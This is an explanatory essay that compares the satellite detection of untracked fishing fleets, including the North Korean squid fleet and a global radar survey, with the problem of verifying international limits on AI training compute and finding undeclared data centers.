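# Dark fishing fleets and the verification of limits on AI computing power

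## Ships that stop reporting and limits on AI computing power

A dark vessel is a ship that does not appear in public tracking data. Most of the world's fishing vessels are dark, some because their owners have something to hide and many because no rule requires them to broadcast their position. Researchers count these ships by marking every vessel in a satellite image of the sea and subtracting the ones that are broadcasting. The counts measure how well an outside observer can find an industry that does not report itself.

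People who want to limit the development of advanced AI have a similar problem and far less data. Several proposals would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. A state that accepted such a cap would want to know whether its rivals were running undeclared data centers, but no inspector has yet had to search for one under a treaty. The fishing record could be a guide to how such a search might go, though the two fields differ in important ways.

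### How governments and the public track ships

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. Maritime authorities introduced it to prevent collisions, but anyone with a receiver can pick up the signal, including companies that use satellites. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on ships of 300 gross tons or more that sail between countries. For most fishing vessels, the government whose flag the vessel flies decides whether to require it. The European Union requires AIS on fishing vessels longer than 15 meters, but elsewhere the requirement often starts at a larger size or does not exist.

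A vessel monitoring system (VMS) is a tracker that a government requires as a condition of fishing. It reports the ship's position privately to that government's fisheries authority, so a trawler can be dark to the public while still visible to the ministry that licensed it.

A coastal state controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the waters up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from its coast, and foreign boats need its permission to fish there. On the high seas beyond, a ship is subject mainly to the laws of its flag state and any rules that state has accepted through regional fisheries organizations.

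Officials use the term illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing for fishing that breaks a law, catch that crews do not report or misreport, and fishing where no conservation rules apply, so some IUU fishing is not a crime. Many fisheries allow transshipment, the moving of catch between ships at sea, under conditions. But it also lets a fishing vessel stay out for months without entering a port, and it can mix illegal catch with legal catch before any inspector sees either.

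A vessel may be dark for ordinary reasons. Its flag state may not require AIS, it may carry only VMS, its transmitter may have failed, or satellites may have lost its signal among thousands of others in crowded water. International guidance also allows a captain to switch AIS off where broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example in waters with pirates.

Darkness and lawbreaking are correlated to some degree. According to *Dark Vessels*, a project description from Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that maps fishing activity, only a handful of the few hundred vessels on the IUU list had broadcast on AIS in the previous two years. Of about 200 vessels with reported cases of forced labor, about a quarter broadcast. But these figures give the share of known offenders that are dark, and an enforcement officer needs the share of dark vessels that are offenders. The listed offenders number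 in the hundreds, while a global radar survey estimated that 72 to 76 percent of all industrial fishing vessels were untracked. Most untracked vessels could therefore be innocent even if nearly every known offender were among them.

To detect dark vessels, researchers need a sensor that does not depend on the ship, and the main one is synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A satellite sends out microwave pulses, records the echoes as it moves along its orbit, and combines them into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. A metal hull returns a strong echo and shows up as a bright spot on dark water, even at night or through cloud. Optical satellites need daylight and clear sky but can give an idea of a ship's speed and course. Global Fishing Watch uses free images from two European satellite families, one radar and one optical, with resolutions of 20 and 10 meters, and reports that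 these reveal most vessels longer than 15 meters. The satellites pass over the world's coasts several times a month, so they only sample the traffic and cannot follow a ship from day to day, and a bright spot does not identify the ship.

### Why compute is the thing to limit

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training run adjusts until the model does its task well. This takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Developers do this work on AI chips, which are processors that carry out many operations at once, and they house the chips by the thousand in data centers that supply power and cooling.

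Chips differ in speed, so policy researchers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts that at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. H100-equivalents measure how fast chips can compute, while FLOP measure the total number of operations performed.

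The argument for regulating compute is that it is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which people can copy easily. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make compute different. Training runs need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny people advanced chips through export controls and licenses. And the number of operations is a measurable but rough proxy for what a model can do.

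The weak part of limiting compute is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^22 in four years, and a fixed threshold would let it through. They propose restricting research on algorithms as well, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to check from outside.

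### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide who has extra duties, but none of the laws below forbids a training run for being too large. The proposed bans come from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction.

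| Threshold | Source | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California's frontier AI transparency law | Developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents | Enacted 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk; developers must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Law |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on the training run | Proposal |
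| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on further training of an existing model | Proposal |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring | Proposal |
| 16 H100-equivalents | MIRI draft | Registration and a place in a declared, monitored facility | Proposal |

In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers of very large models and cloud companies with large computing clusters to report to the federal government, but President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing. According to Ansari, the European, American and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Maritime authorities would have a similar problem if they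 relied on AIS without radar.

The MIRI draft would go much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval, on site, for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each member would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and either move it into a declared facility or declare its existing one. By the same deadline, each member would also have to file a register of locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. An undeclared site is one that should be on such a register but isn't. The ban would begin below the computing power used to train the leading models of its day. DeepSeek-V3, for example, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

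The two kinds of limit fit together through a simple division:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice)

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's speed, and 50 percent utilization. Sixteen H100s, roughly the size of an unregistered cluster just under the limit, would then need 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10^24.

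The same authors judge that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 probably fairly easy, and those with 1,000 uncertain, and that below 100 the search may become quite difficult. These rough judgments have not been tested, whereas fisheries researchers can test their methods against ships of known position. On the authors' assumptions, about 12,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so a secret project on that scale would need a site large enough that they expect intelligence services to find it. A run of 10^24 FLOP, which the draft forbids, would need only about 120 H100s over the same 100 days, and a site that small is close to the size at which they think the search may become quite difficult. MIRI's authors therefore call for sales records, whistleblowers and inspections as well as satellites.

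Treaty writers have sometimes restricted only what they could detect. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 test ban treaty, which exempted underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. They suggest that their own scheme could also be introduced in stages, starting with the largest data centers and moving to smaller ones, but concede that the delay might give states more opportunity to hide chips.

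### Diplomacy in December 2026

Governments have discussed AI a good deal in the second half of 2026, but most of what they have agreed on is not about compute.

In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use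 AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise concerns the use of AI in war, so a country could keep it while training models of any size.

The main instrument in the United States is voluntary. In late September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post on December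 4. An auditor hired by a company can examine the models the company shows, but under the announced terms nobody is responsible for looking for computing sites that a company or state has not disclosed.

No binding international limit on training compute appears to be in force. In April 2026, Ansari described international proposals on compute as conceptual or in early negotiation, and none of the later announcements includes a ceiling on training. The EU's threshold binds companies across 27 countries, but it imposes duties related to large models and does not prohibit training them.

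The lack of a treaty also limits how well maritime terms apply to AI. A vessel is called dark when it is missing from a public broadcast system that already exists. Data centers have no equivalent system and no international register, so an AI data center that goes unannounced today is only keeping its operations private.

### Completeness and correctness

Inspectors checking a declaration must determine whether it lists everything it should and whether the listed things are doing what their owner states. Nuclear inspectors call these completeness and correctness. A fisheries officer checks whether every vessel in the zone is licensed, and then whether each licensed boat caught the species and quantity in its logbook. Under a compute agreement, inspectors would look for undeclared sites, and then check whether the declared chips are running the work their owner states.

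Researchers on AI verification divide the problem in much the same way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checks that declared uses of compute comply with the rules from checks that no undeclared uses exist. Undeclared uses can occur in a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. They can also occur in a known data center whose owner does not declare some of its computing work, which photographs of the building cannot reveal. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs.

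Ships that go dark are mainly relevant to completeness, or whether everything has been reported. A radar image can show that 40 vessels were in a bay when only 10 were broadcasting their positions, but it shows little about what those 10 had in their holds.

The methods differ in whether the verifier must trust the monitored party. Cooperative monitoring depends on reports, devices or access that the monitored party supplies. At sea, VMS works only while the tracker on board is running and reporting accurately. The chip register in the MIRI draft would be a cooperative method for computing. Independent observation, such as detecting ships by radar satellite, needs nothing from the monitored party. Wasil and colleagues suggest infrared imaging for data centers, because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask, but they also list ways to defeat it, such as building underground.

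The two kinds of monitoring depend on each other. A radar detection stands out when it matches no broadcast, and without broadcasts every ship in the image would look equally suspicious. Similarly, satellite images could help expose an undeclared data center only if there were a list of declared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already combines the two, using satellite images to check what states report and to plan visits.

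Researchers disagree about how much independent observation could contribute to a compute agreement. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as devices attached to chips and interviews with staff. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from the factory "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They argue that only a few companies can make the chips, whereas covert sites may be hard to find, and improving techniques for distributed training let several smaller sites do the work of one large one. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about remote sensing, at least for large facilities. None of these authors had a measured detection rate for hidden data centers to settle the dispute, though such rates exist for hidden ships.

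## How four satellite systems exposed the squid fleet off North Korea

In July 2020, Jaeyoon Park, Jungsam Lee and 13 colleagues published *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, a study of a fleet that barely appeared in public tracking data. They estimated that more than 900 vessels from China fished in North Korean waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. The researchers worked at institutions in South Korea, Japan, Australia and the United States, and none in North Korea or China, so their study is a fair test of how much outsiders can learn about an industry in a country that doesn't want them to look.

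### Why the researchers suspected these waters

Several clues pointed to the sea east of the Korean peninsula. According to *Illuminating dark fishing in North Korea*, Global Fishing Watch's short account of the project, catches of Pacific flying squid in South Korea and Japan had fallen by about 80 percent since 2003, despite measures in both countries to protect the stock. Hundreds of small wooden North Korean boats had also drifted onto Japanese and Russian shores, some carrying only human remains.

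The South Korean coast guard watched Chinese vessels sail north through South Korean waters, an average of about 2,000 a year from 2017 to 2019, according to Dongwoo Lee's *East Sea Coast Guard Agency Strengthens Maritime Security*. The vessels went north in April and May, as the squid gathered, and came back in November and December. In 2017 the UN Security Council had banned North Korea from selling or transferring fishing rights, as part of its response to the country's missile tests. So the vessels were apparently heading for waters where no foreign vessel could lawfully buy permission to fish.

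AIS data showed little industrial fishing off North Korea. At a workshop in 2018, Global Fishing Watch and research institutes from Japan and Australia began planning a search that would not depend on the boats' own broadcasts.

### From satellite images to a count of the fleet

The team looked for pair trawlers, which drag one large net between two boats, and lighting vessels, which use rows of bright lamps at night to draw squid to the surface.

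To find the trawlers, Park and colleagues began with 22 days of daytime optical images at a resolution of 3 meters. A 55-meter vessel is only about 18 pixels long in such an image, so its type is hard to make out, but two vessels moving side by side form a distinctive pattern. The researchers trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from examples, to pick out these pairs. Where it found them, the researchers ordered sharper images to confirm what the boats were. The imagery company Planet supplied both kinds of image from two sets of satellites, according to its *Study Utilizes Satellite Data to Expose Illegal Fishing in North Korean Waters*. The team then used radar to check the number and size of the vessels.

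The lighting vessels were easier to find because a sensor on an American satellite records faint light at night. The Chinese boats carry as many as 700 incandescent bulbs and can give off as much light as some football stadiums, according to Hanich and Seto, who worked on the study. North Korean squid boats are wooden, 10 to 20 meters long, and carry 5 to 20 bulbs. The researchers could therefore tell the two fleets apart by brightness, and they checked the brighter group against optical and radar images.

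The other satellite data did not show a vessel's name or home port, so the study used AIS for that. Only a minority of the fleet broadcast AIS signals, but the tracks of those vessels ran between the fishing grounds and ports in China.

| Source | What it added | What it missed | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime optical images | Type of vessel, including trawlers in pairs | Vessels under cloud or outside the area photographed that day | Radar |
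| Radar | Number and size of large metal vessels in any weather | Small wooden boats; often the type of vessel | Night lights for the boats, optical images for the type |
| Night-light images | Nightly record of boats fishing with lamps | Trawlers, which don't lure squid with lamps | Optical images and radar |
| AIS | Identity, course and ports | Most of the fleet | The other three, for numbers but not for identity |

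The weak point is the origin of the trawlers that did not broadcast. Images could show that these trawlers existed and roughly what they were doing, but nothing else identified them. The researchers had to assume that they came from the same places as the trawlers they could follow. That seems reasonable for boats of the same type working the same grounds, and the coast guard had seen Chinese vessels going there, but it is still an assumption about most of the fleet.

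Images from May 28, 2020, in a later season, show why the overlap between satellite systems mattered. Radar picked up more than 600 pair trawlers in North Korean waters that day. Optical images showed fewer because they covered only part of the area, according to Global Fishing Watch's *New Technology Unveils Massive Illegal Fishing by Dark Fleets in North Korea* (2020). The night-light sensor showed very few lighting vessels, since those tend to arrive later in the season. An analyst with only the night images would have concluded that the foreign fleet had hardly arrived.

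### How good the numbers are

The team counted at least 796 pair trawlers and 108 lighting vessels in 2017, and at least 588 pair trawlers and 130 lighting vessels in 2018. These are minimums because the team could not count boats that came and went between images. Global Fishing Watch's *Report Exposes Rampant Illegal Fishing in North Korean Waters* compares the fleet's size to about a third of all the vessels China sends to fish in distant waters.

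The catch estimate is less direct because satellites can't measure how much squid a vessel catches. The researchers multiplied the number of vessels working over time by a typical catch rate for each vessel type. They estimated a catch of more than 160,000 metric tons over the two years, worth over $440 million and roughly equal to the combined catch of Japan and South Korea. Any error in the assumed catch rates carries through to the total.

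Park and colleagues could check their satellite estimates against counts the coast guard had made from a ship. Their estimate of fishing days was 70 percent of the figure implied by the coast guard's counts in one year and 91 percent in the other. That is close agreement for two such different methods, and the satellite figures were lower, as one would expect from minimum counts. The coast guard's figures were an imperfect standard, because it saw boats pass through South Korean waters and had to infer how long they fished once they were out of sight.

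An unnamed UN member state gave its own annual counts to the UN Panel of Experts (2022), which monitored sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council. These counts cover a longer period and make the pattern less clear.

| Year | Vessels from China detected by satellite | Foreign fishing vessels seen entering, per the member state |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | at least 904 | 1,711 |
| 2018 | at least 718 | 2,611 |
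| 2019 | at least 790 | 1,882 |
| 2020 | about 700 | 2,389 |
| 2021 | no figure | 554 |

For 2017 to 2019, the member state's figures average a little over 2,000, which matches the South Korean coast guard's figure for traffic through the East Sea, so the two probably describe the same movement. The member state's figures may be higher than the satellite counts because a boat that makes two trips is counted twice. From 2017 to 2018, however, the satellite count fell by a fifth while the number of entries rose by half. Both sources show a large fleet in every year up to 2020, but they don't reliably show whether it grew or shrank from one year to the next.

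### Whose boats they were

Vessel tracks showed that the fleet came from Chinese ports, but not who had sent it. Global Fishing Watch assumed that Chinese interests owned and ran the vessels, but noted that many lacked proper papers and were probably "three-no boats", with no registration, flag or license. Such boats can leave a Chinese port without the central government's approval, or while officials deliberately ignore them.

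Hanich and Seto argued that the fishing was illegal whether or not China and North Korea had approved it. If they had not, the vessels were breaking the domestic law of one or both countries. If either government had, its approval violated UN sanctions. By their account, the argument applies to fishing after September 2017. The squid season starts in May, so the argument covers all of the 2018 season but only part of the 2017 season. A boat with a North Korean license could have fished lawfully in the first months of the 2017 season, so the count of more than 900 vessels for that year may include some that broke no rule at the time.

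Evidence that North Korea had approved the fishing came from people who boarded boats and collected documents. Inspectors found North Korean licenses on more than 15 Chinese vessels between January and November 2018, according to a Kyodo report quoted in North Korean Economy Watch's *UN panel says North Korea is selling fishing rights*. The UN experts estimated that the country earned $120 million from fishing rights that year, a figure that Marine Link's *Chinese 'Dark Fleets' Fishing off North Korea Despite Sanctions Ban* (2020) repeats from Reuters. NK Pro, a news service that covers North Korea, reported from a draft of the experts' next report that an unnamed state's coast guard had obtained two more documents in November 2020. These were North Korean quarantine rules for Chinese fishing boats and a map of what looked like inspection points and entry routes. North Korea presumably issued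 the rules because it was letting the boats in.

The same human sources badly underestimated the size of the fleet. Fishermen whom inspectors questioned in 2018 put the Chinese fleet at around 200 vessels, less than a third of the satellite minimum for that year. Satellites measured the fleet's size but could not have produced the licenses, which came from the interviews and boardings.

There is much less published evidence about the Chinese government. China told the UN that it had prohibited fishing in North Korean waters, called other allegations "baseless" and asked for more evidence. It also said that the boats' evasion tactics made it hard to verify whether a particular vessel had fished illegally. In 2021 the panel asked China to identify the vessels, their owners and their home ports. China answered that its fishing authority and coastal provinces had strengthened management and told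 companies to obey the UN resolutions. The reply did not identify any boats, and satellite images could not identify them either.

Earlier UN reports had relied on anonymous claims from member states and offered little that a reader could check. Park and colleagues' paper changed that by using mostly commercial and public satellite data, which other analysts could examine without access to government secrets.

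### The larger fleet on the other coast

The researchers' evidence had all pointed to the squid grounds in the east. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, later examined radar images of coastal waters around the world and found that most of the undisclosed fishing off the peninsula had taken place on its western side. Nobody had mapped this fishing before. From 2017 to 2019 those western waters had about 40 fishing vessels per 1,000 square kilometers, the highest density in the world.

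The western fleet peaked every May, when China suspends fishing in its own waters. This suggests that the boats were Chinese and went there to fish during the closure, though a seasonal pattern is weaker evidence of origin than tracking a boat into port.

Park and colleagues missed the vessels in the west in their 2020 study because they were looking for the cause of a squid decline in the east. They used a coast guard count of boats going there and a limited number of days of commercial images. Vessels from China's northern provinces can reach the western grounds without passing through the East Sea, so they would not have shown up in that count. Paolo and colleagues did not need a reason to look in any particular place, because their radar images covered most of the world's industrial fishing grounds.

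AIS data also gives slight evidence of the western fishing. NK Pro's *North Korea reels in cash from fishing permits this year* reports that at least 94 Chinese-flagged vessels entered North Korea's EEZ between July 31 and November 24 of one year, mostly in the west and southwest. The count comes from ship-tracking data, so it leaves out vessels that could not be tracked.

The findings for the eastern waters are sound, but they don't measure all the hidden fishing around North Korea, because the researchers searched hardest where they already had reason to suspect it.

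### Did exposure reduce the fishing?

Global Fishing Watch reports that it saw about 50 percent fewer vessels in the year after the paper came out. The group's fuller account, *A 2020 Analysis*, gives that figure for September through November, the peak of the season. Over the whole of 2020, the analysts found about 700 vessels, compared with at least 790 the year before, a decline of roughly a tenth. This smaller decline is weaker evidence that publicity drove the boats away. The estimated catch for 2020 was about 53,000 tons, worth $170 million, the lowest value in four years.

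The timing is consistent with publicity having reduced the fishing. Fishing was heavy in the spring, the paper appeared in July, and activity dropped in the autumn. But this is hard to test because North Korea had also closed its border early in 2020 in response to the pandemic. Its recorded exports for the first nine months of 2020 were about 9 percent of the total for 2019 (UN Panel of Experts, 2021). Global Fishing Watch attributes the decline to both satellite monitoring and the virus. *No longer a secret* (Park, 2021) says only that the decline "may reflect" the two.

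Other fleets offer a rough comparison. In 2018 about 3,000 small North Korean boats fished in Russian waters, mostly illegally, perhaps because the Chinese trawlers had pushed them out of their own. Their fishing days there fell from 146,800 in 2019 to 6,600 in 2020, according to ABC17 News' *North Korea’s ‘dark’ fishing fleet went quiet in 2020*. Fishing was very low for nearly all of 2020, including the months before the paper appeared, and media reports said that the authorities had barred fishers from going offshore. On the west coast, Paolo and colleagues found that activity dropped by 85 percent when North Korea shut its border. That was a larger drop than in the fleet that had been in the news, although no one had exposed the west coast fleet.

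The border closure is not a complete explanation either. Hundreds of Chinese trawlers were working off the east coast in May 2020, months after the closure began, and the quarantine rules suggest that North Korea was still admitting foreign boats late that year. Some of the fleet may have moved, since Japanese authorities saw many more of these vessels crossing into neighboring waters in 2020.

The member state's figures fit a publicity effect even less well. The number of foreign vessels entering North Korean waters rose by about a quarter in 2020, then fell by more than three-quarters in 2021. Boats could have entered in spring and left early, which would fit both sets of data for 2020. But the large drop came a year later, when, according to the same member state, North Korea had also reduced the area where it permitted fishing. SeafoodSource, a trade publication, noted that a draft of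 the UN report did not explain whether Chinese enforcement or a shortage of fish was responsible. A shortage is plausible, because South Korea's squid catch in its own waters fell another 45.3 percent between 2020 and 2025 as sea temperatures changed, according to The Straits Times' *Squid game on the high seas* (2026).

Experience farther west also gives reason to doubt that being seen is enough to stop illegal fishing. Chinese crews fish illegally near the Northern Limit Line, the disputed sea border between the two Koreas, even though they know the South Korean coast guard can see them. The coast guard counted about 30 boats a day in 2018 and about 100 a day in 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Chinese Fishing Vessels Appearing 100 Times Daily in Our Seas*. South Korea raised the maximum fine fivefold in May 2026, to 1.5 billion won, and announced tougher measures in August, according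 to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils tougher measures to curb illegal Chinese fishing near NLL* (2026). By early October the number of boats had risen from about 80 to about 190, and the coast guard had seized 13 near the line that year, according to Jhoo (2026), in *No. of Chinese boats fishing illegally near NLL more than double*. The autumn fishing season may account for part of the rise.

Publicity may have kept some of the squid boats away in late 2020, but the evidence is thin. The pandemic, North Korea's own permit decisions and the disappearing squid could together account for most of the decline.

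### Looking for a hidden data center

Park and colleagues did not discuss data centers, so applying their work to computing is an inference. Some of their methods should still carry over.

Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method misses 30 percent of undeclared sites and another misses 40 percent. If the misses are unrelated, only 12 percent of sites escape both. If the second method misses every site that the first misses, 30 percent still escape, and the second method adds nothing. Radar was valuable off North Korea because it works through cloud. For data centers, satellite photographs and heat sensing both need a view from above, so building underground could weaken both. Chip sales records or a whistleblower would fail for other reasons, so adding either to a satellite might help more than adding a second satellite.

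The Korean search was also affordable because it worked in stages. The researchers used cheap, blurry images of a wide area to decide where to buy sharp ones. An agency looking for data centers could likewise screen a whole country for large buildings with unusual power or cooling equipment, then use its best imagery and its limited inspection requests on the few that looked odd. False alarms in the first stage do little harm, because the second stage removes them. Misses are more serious, since a site that the first stage overlooks never reaches the second. Park and colleagues could find pair trawlers because they had trained their network to look for pairs. A screen built around today's typical data center could miss one with a different design, and the fleet on the west coast is a good reason to devote part of any search to places that nobody suspects.

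Fast detection matters more for computing than it did for squid fishing. The evidence from the 2017 season came out in July 2020. At that pace, evidence of a secret 100-day training run would come out more than two years after the run ended. Part of the delay, however, came from inventing the method. Once the team had it, they processed images from late May 2020 in time to publish them that summer. A building also stays in one place, so even a slow search might find the site, though perhaps not the run.

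Satellite images might reveal a large computing site long before anyone can prove who is responsible for it, including who owns the chips, what they are running and whether the government knew. Unlike a trawler without a flag, a data center at least stands on some state's territory. But the host government could still respond as China did, by denying that it had approved anything and asking for details that satellites can't supply.

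The sanctions on North Korea avoided part of this problem by making the fishing illegal whether or not the two governments had approved it. A compute agreement could do the same by making the host state responsible for any undeclared site on its territory, whoever built it. Inspectors could then treat an undeclared site as a breach without having to prove that the government had ordered it. The MIRI draft partly does this, since it includes a duty to find and declare clusters.

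## The global radar survey of fishing vessels and what its detection rates mean

Paolo and colleagues found the fleet off North Korea's west coast in a global survey. They ran a single procedure on about 750,000 radar images of the world's coastal seas and compared the ships in them with 53 billion AIS messages. The images came from two European satellites, Sentinel-1A and Sentinel-1B, and cover 2017 to 2021. The team also measured how often the radar missed ships of different sizes. Anyone planning a search for undeclared data centers would want to know how often their own methods miss data centers of different sizes.

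### From a bright pixel to an untracked ship

The procedure starts by looking for pixels that are much brighter than the water around them. For each pixel, a program takes a ring of surrounding sea and calculates its average brightness and its standard deviation, which measures how much the brightness varies. It flags the pixel if

pixel brightness > background average + n × background standard deviation

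The cutoff varies with the background because wind and waves change how bright the sea looks. A fixed cutoff high enough for a rough day would miss small boats on a calm one.

Suppose the water's brightness averages 10 in invented units, with a standard deviation of 2, and n is 14. The cutoff is then 38, so the program detects a boat with a brightness of 60. A large ship inside the ring might raise the average to 12 and the standard deviation to 5. The cutoff would then be 82, and the program would not detect the boat. Paolo and colleagues found a lower detection rate for ships less than a kilometer apart, which matters because fishing boats often work close together.

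The multiplier n sets the balance between missed boats and false alarms. The researchers used values from 14 to 24, depending on the satellite and the year, because the quality of the images changed over time. In each period they chose the value at which the program found 60 percent of broadcasting vessels 15 to 20 meters long. The detection rate for small boats therefore depends partly on this choice, because with a lower n the program would have found more of them but also mistaken more waves for boats.

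A neural network then takes a small image tile around each bright spot, predicts whether it contains a real object and estimates the object's length. The team trained and tested the network on about 12,000 tiles that people had labeled, including difficult ones with ice, rocks and image faults. It classified 97.5 percent of the test tiles correctly. The typical error in its length estimates was 22 meters, more than the length of the smallest boats in the survey.

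Cars on coastal highways can cause false detections. A car's motion shifts its radar echo, so it can appear in the image more than a kilometer from the road, sometimes in the water. The researchers calculated where fast cars near the coast would appear and discarded about 1 percent of all detections for this reason. They also excluded icy seas and everything within a kilometer of the shore.

The next job is to decide which of the remaining ships were broadcasting. This is harder than it sounds, since a ship's last AIS message may be minutes or hours older than the image. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, had worked out a solution using a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions. The data show where a tug moving at 10 knots, for example, tends to be ten minutes later. From many such patterns the program draws a map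 of where each broadcasting ship probably was when the satellite passed. Paolo and colleagues scored every possible pairing of a ship and a detection:

score = probability of the ship being at that spot × chance that the radar would detect it × agreement between the two lengths

The program accepts the best pair, removes both from the list and repeats. Detections without a good enough match count as dark vessels.

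The number of ships counted as dark depends on the cutoff for matching a radar detection to a ship's broadcast. A cutoff that is too strict would count broadcasting ships as dark, and one that is too loose would match dark ships to other ships' broadcasts. The researchers calculated that about 17 million broadcasting ships should have been visible in the images, then chose the cutoff that produced 17 million matches. This should make the total about right, but individual matches may still be wrong, so the survey is better evidence about a fleet than about one ship.

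Finally, another network sorts the ships into fishing and non-fishing vessels. A trawler covers only a few pixels, so the network relies on the ship's estimated length and on 11 maps of its surroundings, including water depth, distance from port and traffic. It was right about 90 percent of the time. But it learned from ships that broadcast their identity over AIS, and the authors expect it to mistake some fishing boats for other vessels in places where hardly any ships do, such as Southeast Asia.

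### What the 72 to 76 percent covers

At a typical moment, the survey area contained about 63,300 detectable vessels, and about 30,000 of them matched no public AIS track. Paolo and colleagues estimate that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 percent of other vessels, mostly transport and energy ships.

These ranges are narrower than the real uncertainty because they reflect only the last step, where the result depends on the share of ships assumed in advance to be fishing boats. Changing that assumption moves the estimated share of untracked vessels that were fishing boats from 63 to 77 percent. The ranges do not account for boats the radar missed or for incorrect matches.

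The figure covers vessels absent from public AIS data, including those with a lawful reason to be dark. Some of the "untracked" ships were broadcasting, but satellites lost their signals or governments restricted the data from receivers on land. Poor satellite reception could explain many of the missing transport and energy ships in Asia, according to the paper.

The global share of untracked boats is based on the average number of vessels present at each place, not on a list of boats. The researchers calculated that average by dividing the number of detections by the number of satellite passes, so a boat that fishes 300 days a year counts ten times as much as one that fishes 30. The images covered a little over 15 percent of the ocean, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. Farther out, 60 to 90 percent of fishing vessels use AIS, so including the high seas would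 have made the untracked share somewhat lower. The survey also missed most boats under 15 meters, which are less likely to carry AIS, and including them would have raised the share.

The radar survey changed estimates of where industrial fishing happens, as well as how much there is. AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia do similar amounts, but 70 percent of the fishing vessels detected by radar were in Asia. Europe's share looked larger in the AIS data because its boats broadcast their positions. A list of data centers built from public records could be skewed in the same way, toward countries that publish building permits and have local reporters who look into new construction.

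The survey's trends are more reliable than its totals. If the radar misses the same share of boats every year, the misses don't affect the percentage change from one year to the next. Paolo and colleagues found that fishing fell by 12 percent at the start of the pandemic while transport and energy traffic held steady, a comparison that can be accurate even if the radar missed some boats.

### How often the radar misses a ship

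The researchers measured the detection rate using ships that had sent an AIS position within two minutes of an image. Those ships should have been in the image, so the detection rate, or recall, is the share of them that the program found. It was about 60 percent for vessels 15 to 20 meters long, about 80 percent for those between 25 and 50 meters, and more than 95 percent for those above 50 meters. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, with more than 70 percent for 25-meter vessels and more than 90 percent for vessels of 50 meters and over.

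Many industrial fishing vessels are between 10 and 20 meters long, where the detection rate falls quickly, so Paolo and colleagues think the true fleet is probably substantially larger than the one they counted. Detection also depends on hull material, the ship's orientation and the state of the sea. A ship side-on to the radar is easier to see than one pointing toward it, and a rough sea can hide a small boat.

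False positives were harder to measure, because there is no record of where ships were absent. The researchers counted the detections that matched no broadcast in low-traffic waters far from shore, off countries where most ships broadcast. If all of these were false, false detections would make up about 2 percent of the data. Some were probably real ships, so the true rate is likely lower.

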